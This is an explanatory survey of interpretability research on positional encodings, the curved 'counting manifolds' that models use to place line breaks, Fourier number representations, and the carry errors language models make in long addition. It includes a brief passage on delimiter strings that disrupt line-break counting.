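sin(i / 10000^(2j/d)) and cos(i / 10000^(2j/d))

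Each pair is a point on a circle. The fastest point goes round once every 6.3 tokens, and the slowest takes about 60,000. Moving five tokens along the text moves the point on a given circle by the same angle from any starting position, so a network can express "five tokens back" as a rotation.

Newer models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek use rotary position encodings instead, as Luo and Love (2025) explain in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier one. The dot product of the two, which is large when they point the same way, determines how strongly the head attends to that earlier token. A rotary encoding first rotates both vectors by angles proportional to their positions. If R(x) is a rotation by the angle x, then for a query q at position m and a key k at position n

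R(mθ)q · R(nθ)k = q · R((n − m)θ)k

Only the distance between the two tokens remains. These particular circles come from a formula the model's designers chose, so finding them in a model shows nothing about what training produced.

### The helix in GPT-2

GPT-2, from 2019, learned a separate vector for each of 1,024 positions instead of using such a formula. In the smallest version, these vectors have 768 values, but three dimensions account for about 90% of their variance, and the positions form a helix in those three dimensions. The helix is also clear in the medium and large versions and in five copies that Stanford trained, but much fainter in GPT-2-XL.

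The helix gives each position its own point, but GPT-2 doesn't need that much detail. Averaging the position vectors over every ten consecutive tokens, so that they share one position, hardly changes the model's output. The attention heads that find the previous token still find it. Performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100.

This is because GPT-2 has a second source of information about order. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so early heads that spread their attention over all of these tokens produce outputs that carry information about position. Some heads in layers 2 and 3 then give higher attention scores to later positions but a lower score to the current token. Since these heads can't attend to future tokens, the previous token gets the highest score.

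These heads do need precise position information. Averaging that information just before layer 2, after the first layers have updated it, badly damages their ability to find the previous token. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies five heads in layers 1 and 2 that re-encode position in this way. Testing only the original helix would wrongly suggest that GPT-2 needs only a rough position.

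Other models that learn their position vectors don't always form a helix. Luo and Love measured how similar the vectors for different positions are. In GPT-2, the similarity rises and falls periodically with distance, much as it does in the 350-million-parameter version of OPT, an open model family. The smallest OPT model and those larger than the 350-million-parameter version don't show this pattern. In Galactica, which was trained on academic papers, the smaller models show it, but in the largest one similarity mostly declines with distance. Models trained on Python code show different patterns. Luo and Love don't determine whether the oscillations help the models or are a by-product of training.

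### When should a line end?

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line breaks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, lines have at most 50 characters. The current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9, including the space before it, so the model should break the line. They contrast this with atomic number 50, where the next word, "tin", fits. The limit isn't in the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines. Claude did this for every width they tried between 15 and 150 characters, usually by the third line.

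Five attention heads in the first layer make an initial estimate of the character count. Each attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of the line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The attention that still goes to the line break indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The head converts this to a number of characters, at about four per token, and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

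Probes that chose among 150 possible character counts were typically off by about 5. An error that size matters little in most prose, but even an error of one can break a program.

### Why the count follows a curved path

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations in layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance between these averages. The counts follow a helix-like path in the first three dimensions, and it twists further in the other three.

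The counts lie on a curved path, even though a linear probe predicted them almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). A straight line long enough to keep 150 counts clearly apart would need very large activations at one end. Transformers also rescale their activations to a similar size before each block, which removes much of the difference between a short vector and a long one in the same direction. On a curve, the activations for all the counts can be similar in size and still be a reasonable distance from their neighbours.

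Extra dimensions can place neighbouring counts further apart. In a simplified example, 150 counts are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, which puts neighbours 0.042 apart. Suppose each count instead has a position on two circles, with the counts going round the first once and the second five times, and both circles are shrunk so that the vectors still have length 1. Neighbours are then 0.15 apart, more than three times as far. Counts that differ by 30 share a position on the second circle but have different positions on the first.

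The drawback is that distant counts can look alike. In this example, the cosine similarity of two counts falls to −0.10 when they differ by 15 and rises again to 0.65 when they differ by 30. Claude's representations of counts show a weaker rebound, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They prove that it follows from representing many points in a few dimensions. With 150 dimensions, each count can be similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all others, but in the best approximation with five or six dimensions, similarity rises and falls with distance.

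The real path is less regular than two circles, and the model spaces large counts less finely than small ones. Still, Fourier components explained at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the width of earlier lines on a second curved path, at the tokens for the line breaks. Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the two paths. Their query weights and key weights rotate one path against the other, so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. On a single circle with period T, a head that turns the count i forward by ε would give a line width k the score

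cos(2π(k − i − ε)/T)

which is highest when exactly ε characters remain. The Clock algorithm scores its candidate answers by the same kind of comparison between angles. Two numbers on straight lines would not work here, because a dot product would simply multiply them, and the product keeps growing without any peak where they match.

One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain. The first one that Gurnee and colleagues examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model combines about three heads with different offsets, each most sensitive over a different range. The sum of their outputs traces a two-dimensional curve, with the possible numbers of remaining characters evenly spaced along it.

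Near the end of the network, the model represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word along almost perpendicular directions. Whether the word fits depends on which of the two is larger, and this arrangement allows a flat boundary to separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from averaged activations and applied it to real text, where it ranked a place with a line break above a place without one 91% of the time. Some of the errors arise because the model can't always predict the next word.

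### Changing the count by hand

To check that the model uses these paths, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions that carry the count in an early layer and, for comparison, deleted random directions. Deleting the count directions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens.

They also made the model treat the 42 characters in the aluminum example as some other count c. To do this they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for c:

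h̃ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They made this change at the last two tokens in three early layers, setting the earlier token's count 6 lower to keep the two consistent. The model then added or left out the line break according to the new count, even when they changed only the six dimensions of the path. Changing the estimate of the remaining space had a similar effect. These results are stronger evidence than a deletion would be, because the output moved in the predicted direction.

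### Characters that disturb the count

Gurnee and colleagues next looked at what else the counting heads do in ordinary text. In git diffs, which list changes to a file, heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended to the string @@ instead. This string marks a boundary in a diff, so it may make sense to start counting from it.

This suggested an input that would make the model fail. When Gurnee and colleagues put @@ into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. They call such inputs "visual illusions". The string also caused errors when they asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

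They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same place. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and the break usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these were also code or delimiters, such as >>, }} and ||. Pairs that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to disrupt the prediction more.

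For an auditor, this is a rare case where studying a mechanism revealed a failure that few people would have thought to test for. Testing random pairs would eventually have found some of the same strings, but wouldn't have explained why they matter or suggested looking at other delimiters. However, the explanation doesn't predict how large the error will be for a given string, and all 180 pairs were tested on a single example.

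### Do open models count the same way?

Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated the observations on open models in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*. They wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of up to 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained a linear probe for the count at every layer:

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe (R²) | Layer of best probe |
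|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% across the Gemma 3 family | 0.49 | 18 |

Model size alone doesn't explain the differences. Pythia-410m did far better than GPT-2-XL, which has more than three times as many parameters. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matters more. The probe score doesn't predict how well a model does the task either. The two Pythia models have nearly the same score, but one predicts almost twice as many line breaks as the other.

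Most of the models represented the count along a smooth, ordered path. Unlike in Claude, the best layer was never among the first two, and the first three dimensions held nearly all of the structure, while the next three were less consistent. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the path made one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. Since all the lines had the same width limit, we can't tell whether the length of a turn would change with the width.

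In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the path. Deleting the three main directions in layer 5 made its line breaks much less accurate, while deleting three random directions had little or no effect.

Todd and colleagues then trained the model to bring its counts closer to a perfect helix, without rewarding it for correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced the error further, to 4.6, but barely changed how well the counts fit a helix. When they copied only the improved helix back into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Training on the helix must therefore have improved other parts of the computation, and how well a model's counts fit a helix is a poor guide to how accurately it counts.

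Language models also compare two curved paths in tasks other than line breaking. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a set number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 track how much of the sentence is left. On random strings of equal length, the same heads compare the current position with the length of earlier strings, using aligned paths with the same ringing as in Claude. They were also active near the end of DNA sequences, table cells and a number written to about 15 digits. The researchers didn't switch the heads off in those cases, so how much each task depends on them is untested.

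Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied a different problem, counting a particular letter in a word, in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They prompted open models from 2024 with text such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Probes could still read the count from early and middle layers, but a few components in the last layers lowered the score of the correct answer, so the models failed at a later stage than counting.

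### How the counting path forms

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026), Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text and tracked the path as it developed. The path emerged fairly suddenly, just as the network began to place line breaks accurately. Deleting the directions that would later carry the count had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the path approached its final shape.

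In the modular addition networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, by contrast, most of the mechanism was in place well before accuracy on new sums improved. Chaudhari links the transition to the network's escape from a saddle point, a region where training slows because the loss is nearly flat in most directions and falls in only a few. Smaller starting weights delayed the transition. All the text had the same line width, so the network never had to infer the width from earlier lines. The experiment also does not show how the heads that compare count and width develop in a model like Claude.

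## Why do these circles appear, and does finding one show that the model uses it?

A list of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in web text already has Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, probably because people write round numbers more often than others. Fu and colleagues found spikes at the same periods in every pretrained model they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer models such as Mamba, and the 2010s word embeddings GloVe and FastText. Because the pattern is so common, an auditor learns little about a particular model from finding it.

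### Why a spike isn't enough

Fu and colleagues proved that embeddings can have as much power as one likes at period T while no linear probe reads n mod T from them much better than by guessing. Their proof uses an invented embedding with a single value per number. Write n as r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the full periods below n, so that 17 is 7 + 1 × 10. The embedding is

e(n) = A·r + B·m

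A large A pushes numbers with different last digits apart, and a large B scatters numbers that share a last digit. In one of their illustrations, T is 10, A is 5, and B is either 0.03 or 31:

| Number | Position with B = 0.03 | Position with B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 35.03 | 66 |
| 27 | 35.06 | 97 |
| 997 | 37.97 | 3,104 |
| 18 | 40.03 | 71 |
| 21 | 5.06 | 67 |

With B = 0.03, all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so a probe can read the last digit perfectly. With B = 31, the number 17 lies right next to 21 and far from 27. A linear probe can only cut this line into ten stretches and assign one digit to each, and because any long stretch contains all ten digits about equally often, the best such probe gets only about 11% of the 1,000 numbers right, compared with 10% for guessing.

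Both versions have exactly the same power at period 10. Counting the shorter waves that also repeat every ten numbers, the total for N numbers is

Φ = N·A²·(T² − 1)/12

and B doesn't appear in it.

The theorem also has a converse: if Φ is zero, the average embedding is the same for every remainder, and a logistic-regression probe, the kind Fu and colleagues trained, can't do better than guessing. They state this for all linear probes, which is slightly too strong. For example, if three even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2 and three odd ones at 1, 1 and −2, both groups average 0, but a linear probe that splits them at 0 still classifies four of the six correctly.

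### The same text, different networks

To compare real networks, Fu and colleagues trained several with around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained probes to read remainders from the embeddings of 0 to 999 and scored them with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 (here written as 100) for a perfect score:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

For period 10, a κ of 85 means that the probe gets the last digit right for about 87% of the numbers.

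| Source of the numbers' representation | κ, period 2 | κ, period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| Raw counts of number tokens | chance | chance |

The LSTM does no better than the raw counts, despite its stronger period-10 signal. Using fewer layers didn't help, but giving it a residual stream like the transformer's raised κ to 85 for period 2 and 39 for period 10.

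Fu and colleagues next kept the transformer and altered what it could learn from the text. The spikes survived every alteration, but the last digit became harder to read:

| Change during training | κ, period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible at once | 77.2 |
| At most 64 tokens visible at once | 72.0 |
| At most 1 number visible at once | 45.0 |
| At most 2 tokens visible at once | 40.6 |
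| Each text's numbers swapped for a run of numbers from elsewhere | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random, with the overall frequencies kept | chance |

The frequencies alone are therefore enough to produce spikes, but a readable last digit also requires information about the words and other numbers that tend to appear near each number.

The optimizer, the rule for updating the weights in response to errors, matters less. Switching from Muon to the more common AdamW lowered κ from 85.4 to 72.1 in the transformer but raised it from 76.7 to 80.1 in Mamba-2, another recurrent design.

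For networks that train only on addition, the result depends on the tokenizer. If it splits long numbers into groups of three digits, 700 + 600 within a group becomes 300 with a carry, so the network has to add modulo 1,000. Transformers trained on such sums, with up to nine digits, reached nearly perfect κ for periods 2, 5 and 10 with either optimizer. When every number and sum fitted in one token, the network didn't need to add modulo 1,000, and κ stayed near chance. One of these networks still learned to add pairs it hadn't seen, so a network may be able to add even if an auditor can't read the last digit from its embeddings.

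The periods also depend on the number base. Training on addition in base 15 made the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 readable, while training in base 16 produced no readable remainders.

Large finished models usually have the readable structure. Fu and colleagues tested eight models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, and all of them had a κ of at least 98 for periods 2, 5 and 10. For period 7, most were at chance, but the largest, DeepSeek-V3, reached 84.

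### Where the ring of months comes from

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the ring of months from word counts. They start from the observation that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January and February go together about as often as July and August do, once we allow for how common each word is:

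P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(distance between i and j)

If we write the values of C in a 12-by-12 table, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table, which are the independent patterns that word-embedding algorithms extract, are always sine and cosine waves. Month number x therefore gets the embedding

[a₁ cos(2πx/12), a₁ sin(2πx/12), a₂ cos(4πx/12), a₂ sin(4πx/12), …]

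up to a constant factor. In Wikipedia, C falls off roughly exponentially with distance, and in that case the strengths a₁, a₂ and so on shrink as the waves get shorter. The two strongest directions then draw a circle, and the others add ripples. Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives them an open curve. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, this curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years.

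The circle can form without sentences that mention two months. When Karkada and colleagues erased all the statistics on pairs of months, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Other words also provide information about the season. For example, "ski" appears more often near December than near August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order.

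The proofs cover word embeddings, and the evidence that they extend to language models is that the predicted shapes closely match those in Gemma 2 2B. The theory alone also doesn't explain the spikes for ordinary numbers. If numbers appear together less often the further apart they are, long waves dominate. A spike at period 10 would require an additional pattern, such as numbers that differ by 10 appearing together more often than numbers that differ by 9.

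A circle that comes from word counts may have nothing to do with calculation, which fits the finding that Llama 3.1 8B doesn't add months on its month circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) distinguish such circles from those a network forms to compute. They trained a small network to compress lists of words that occur together in Wikipedia passages. It placed the months in a circle because this arrangement saves space by letting "December" help reconstruct "Christmas". The circle disappeared when the network had more room.

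In modular addition, each pair of numbers occurs only once, so a circle can't come from some numbers appearing together more often than others. Prieto and colleagues kept only the sine and cosine directions in the embeddings of a network trained on this task, replacing over 90% of the dimensions with their averages, and accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. When they removed those directions instead, accuracy fell to 3%.

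Researchers still disagree about why training produces these waves. *Alternating Gradient Flows*, a theoretical paper from 2025, lists four earlier explanations, including the symmetry of the task and a bias towards simple solutions, and then offers its own. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the analysis to a broader family of tasks, where each neuron again converges to a single frequency.

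These curves may also help the model compute. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, point out that the next layer can easily take weighted sums of the values it receives. A weighted sum can return a quantity z if z lies on a simple arc, and weighted sums can also return z² and more complicated functions if the path bends through further dimensions. They found that the rings of days and months in Mistral 7B, which look flat in the usual two-dimensional pictures, do bend in a third dimension.

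### A ladder of evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about the inside of a model with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It distinguishes correlations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence for one doesn't establish the next. For number circles, the results of Fu and colleagues are a reason to divide correlations further, into patterns and readable quantities. An auditor could then use a ladder like this, with the weakest evidence at the top:

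| Evidence | Studies of this kind | What it permits an auditor to claim |
|---|---|---|
| A visible pattern | Fourier spikes, rings in principal components | The representations have a regularity with this period |
| A readable quantity | Probes for remainders, digits or character counts | The activation carries this quantity, for inputs like those tested |
| A quantity that changes the output when altered | Patching GPT-J's helix, changing Claude's character count | The answer depends on it, for the prompts and changes tested |
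| A full account of the computation | Small modular addition networks, in large part | What the network will answer on untested inputs, including its errors |

Models often don't use a quantity that a probe can read. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes networks that process nested brackets. Probes could read how deep the nesting was, how far apart brackets were in the nested structure, and which bracket was the last still open. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, but blocking attention to the last open bracket made performance collapse.

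*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar result in a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. It examines a probe that uses the model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. Deleting the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the answers. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%.

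The opposite mismatch also occurs in image models that count objects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that middle-layer activations at the objects influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could easily read the count from the activations at the objects, but those activations no longer influenced the answer. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

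Whether a curve matters can also depend on the task. Sai Sumedh R. (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B decides which of two numbers is larger. The model's number representations are curved, but it mostly uses straight-line codes for this task. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) shows in a minimal network that researchers can alter one operation on a number without preserving the whole curve.

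Sometimes the directions a probe reads coincide with those that control the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions found by Feucht and colleagues' Fourier probes overlapped substantially with those that control the model's answers on both sums and calendar questions, even though the probes were trained only on plain sums.

Researchers can also badly underestimate the importance of a set of directions if they intervene on it alone. In Gemma 4 12B, the 11 most Fourier-like directions recover only 23% of the effect on the answer. Juan and colleagues found that the other 11 recover about 7% on their own, and the full effect appears only when both sets change together.

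*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that a model's descriptions of colours and temperatures changed smoothly as researchers moved its activations along a curve. This is good evidence that the activations on the curve affect the output. It doesn't show that the model normally uses the positions in between, and for weekdays Gupta and colleagues found evidence that it doesn't.

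Researchers don't yet have a full account of any language model's arithmetic, and even for the small networks they still disagree about one step.

An auditor may also want to explain a single mistake, but most intervention studies report averages over many prompts. Suppose a model writes 1,240 on an invoice instead of 1,250, and someone attributes the error to the circle that encodes the tens digit. Joshi and colleagues would class this as a claim about what would have happened in one particular case. To test it, the auditor could rerun the prompt with the angle corrected and check whether the model writes 1,250. If it does, the correction would have fixed this invoice, but extending the explanation to other invoices would require an account of the computation that covers them too.

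## Which arithmetic errors does the internal geometry explain?

In most experiments on number circles, researchers patched only the sums that the model got right. Starting with the wrong answers helps show which errors the geometry can explain. The largest collection of wrong answers comes from commercial models, and studying it doesn't require access to their activations.

### How commercial models get long sums wrong

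Bie and colleagues at Google asked six models to add two numbers and write only the answer. They drew 100 random pairs for each length from 1 to 100 digits, giving 10,000 sums per model. All six models became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits.

Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. The right answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but moving the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. An answer counts as misaligned if its first six digits match those of the shifted sum, here 567900, which would happen by chance in about 0.002% of answers.

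A close carry error is a wrong carry decision in a column whose total is just below or just at the threshold for carrying. If a column adds up to 9 and the model carries a 1, the digit to its left comes out 1 too high, as in 10 + 19 = 39. If the column adds up to 10 and the model omits the carry, that digit comes out 1 too low, as in 11 + 19 = 20. Bie and colleagues looked only at the leftmost wrong digit, because models write numbers from left to right. A random wrong digit would fit this description only about 2% of the time.

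| Model | Errors in these two classes | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, at least 50% too long and sometimes thousands of digits long. A misaligned answer is usually wrong in most of its digits and often about ten or a thousand times too large. A close carry error may change only one digit and leave a number that looks reasonable to someone checking the figures.

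Token length explains part of the misalignment. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one, which is about one token in each case. In the three models with longer tokens, the misalignment rate rose and fell with a period of three digits as the numbers got longer. This fits GPT-5's better accuracy on numbers whose length is a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. Overall, though, misalignment was more common in the models that read one digit at a time, so longer tokens aren't necessarily worse.

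### Does each carry fail on its own?

For close carries, Bie and colleagues tried a very simple model. Each close carry fails with the same probability p, whatever happened at the others, so a sum with n close carries comes out right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 1%, a model would get a sum with 15 close carries right 86% of the time. To test the idea, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many of those carries the model got right before its first failure. The counts mostly followed the predicted distribution, and Gemma 3 27B matched it best. Several models failed less often than predicted at the last close carry.

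Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue against independent errors. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including addition, and found that a constant risk per output token fit the results poorly. They suggest that small errors in attention build up over a long input and cause a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. For numbers with c digits, their formula for the accuracy is

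a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where γ is the incomplete gamma function and Γ the ordinary one. The noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can go wrong come from fitting the formula to observed accuracy. When q is 2, it simplifies to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0005, accuracy would be 99.3% at 20 digits, 71% at 40 and 27% at 80. If the risk per digit were constant and accuracy at 20 digits were the same, accuracy at 80 would be 97.3%.

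The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Bie and colleagues tested sums of similar length, whereas Raju and Netrapalli varied the length. Both results could be right if the risk of an error at each carry grows with the length of the numbers.

The formula of Raju and Netrapalli fit Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on ordinary addition, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro until the prompt prescribed a digit-by-digit procedure. They suspect that without such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro uses different methods for sums of different lengths. If so, an auditor couldn't extrapolate from its accuracy on short sums to long ones.

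Newer models have replaced all of these, and there is little evidence about the mistakes the newer ones make. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check from June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got 35 out of 35 multiplications right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30. The check repeated only seven problems five times each, the largest multiplying two nine-digit numbers, so it is too small to show whether the old error classes persist in the newer models at a lower rate.

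### Why a 9 in the next column causes trouble

A model that writes a sum from left to right must compute each carry before it writes the columns that produce it. *The Lookahead Limitation* describes a rule for models that look only one column ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the units. A model that ignores the units has to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

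*The Lookahead Limitation* predicts that this rule gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time when adding two three-digit numbers, but it treats all sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 comes up one time in ten, so the rule should succeed about 95% of the time. Mistral 7B (2023) got 94.6% right. Gemma 7B (2024) got 97.1%, which is slightly more than the rule should achieve.

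The rule predicts where these models struggle. Both did worst on the first digit when the tens digits added up to 9, and did well on other sums with carries. A longer chain of carries doesn't always make a sum harder. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three checkpoints from different stages of a model's training. The checkpoints got 96.8% to 100% of sums right when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8% when the digits only appeared to produce such a chain.

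### The noisy carry model

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, replace the guess with a risk that varies smoothly. They define the carry potential Φ of a column as the value it receives from the columns to its right, before rounding down:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the one after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. Wen and colleagues suppose that the model has only an imprecise estimate of Φ, which differs from the true value by a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The model rounds this estimate down, so it gets the carry wrong when the error pushes the estimate past a whole number. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of a wrong carry is

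P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The first term is the risk of missing a carry and the second the risk of adding a false one.

In 142 + 231 + 324 = 697, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits to 7, so Φ = 0.9 + 0.07 = 0.97 for the hundreds column. The correct carry is 0, but an estimate at least 0.03 too high produces a carry of 1 and the answer 797. With σ = 0.05, the probability of this error is Q(0.03/0.05) = Q(0.6), or about 27%. The risk of missing a carry is essentially zero.

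For 121 + 212 + 132 = 465, the tens digits add up to 6 and the units digits to 5, so Φ = 0.65. A false carry would require an error of 0.35, which is seven standard deviations, so its probability is negligible. Wen and colleagues fitted σ to much longer sums, so these two examples illustrate the formula but don't predict what a model will do with three-digit numbers.

The digits of Φ after the decimal point are the remaining digits of the correct answer, such as 97 in 697 and 65 in 465. A digit is therefore at risk when the correct digit to its right is a 9 or a 0. With only two numbers, a close carry, as Bie and colleagues define it, is exactly a column whose left neighbour has Φ between 0.9 and 1.1.

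The two models still make different predictions, because Bie and colleagues assign the same risk to every close carry, while the formula assigns a far higher risk to a carry potential of 0.99 than to one of 0.91. Sorting the commercial models' errors by the digits further to the right would be an easy way to decide between them.

### How well the formula fits

Wen and colleagues tested the formula on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025 that writes one digit per token. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and stopped each answer at the first wrong digit, so that no error could result from an earlier one. Errors were common where Φ was near a whole number and rare halfway between two whole numbers. The best fit had σ ≈ 0.05 and explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. In the column the researchers studied most closely, 93% of the wrong digits were off by one.

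The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers, with σ ≈ 0.05, and in Gemma 3 4B, with σ ≈ 0.07. For Qwen3-4B, the noise increased steeply with the number of addends, from 0.05 for three to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. According to the formula, that makes even the safest columns unreliable:

| Carry potential Φ | Three addends (σ = 0.05) | Four addends (σ = 0.12) | Five addends (σ = 0.25) |
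|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 27% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.90 | 2.3% | 20% | 34% |
| 0.65 | below 0.001% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 0.50 | below 0.001% | 0.003% | 5% |

The first and last digits of the answer don't follow the pattern of the others, which is another reason not to apply the fitted σ to the hundreds column of a three-digit sum.

The formula also seems to predict where errors occur better than how many occur. In long sums of random numbers, δ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.05, the formula predicts errors in about 4% of the columns that can receive a carry, and entirely correct answers to about two thirds of the ten-digit sums. Qwen3-4B got only 28% of them right. Errors at the two ends and errors larger than one may explain some of the gap, but an auditor shouldn't use the fitted σ to estimate how many sums a model will get wrong.

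The word "noise" can mislead here, because the same prompt should give the same answer every time. Wen and colleagues always took the model's most probable token. A 27% risk means the model gets about 27 wrong out of 100 different sums with this carry potential. The noise stands for whatever distinguishes those sums from the ones it gets right.

### What the activations add

So far, the noise model uses only the digits of the problems and the model's answers. Wen and colleagues also examined the activations in the final layer. These form ten clusters, one for each digit the model is about to write, and each cluster splits by the size of the carry. If the digits in a column add to 3, for example, the model should write 3, 4 or 5 when the carry is 0, 1 or 2. The activations for such columns lie along a path through these three clusters in order of Φ, and the off-by-one errors lie mostly in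 the gaps between clusters.

For the steering test, Wen and colleagues pushed activations along the line from the cluster for 4 to the cluster for 5. They report the push that changed the model's answer in four cases:

| Model's answer | Correct answer | Φ | Push needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.36 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.96 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.00 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.62 | +0.5 |

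The two wrong answers changed more easily than the two right ones, as the noise model predicts, but this is weak evidence that the model uses a carry potential. The model computes its scores directly from the final layer, so shifting that layer's activations from the 4s towards the 5s should favour 5 however the model reached its original answer. Wrong answers may also be easier to change because the model was less certain of them. A stronger test would change the estimated carry in an earlier layer, before the model combines it with the column's own digits.

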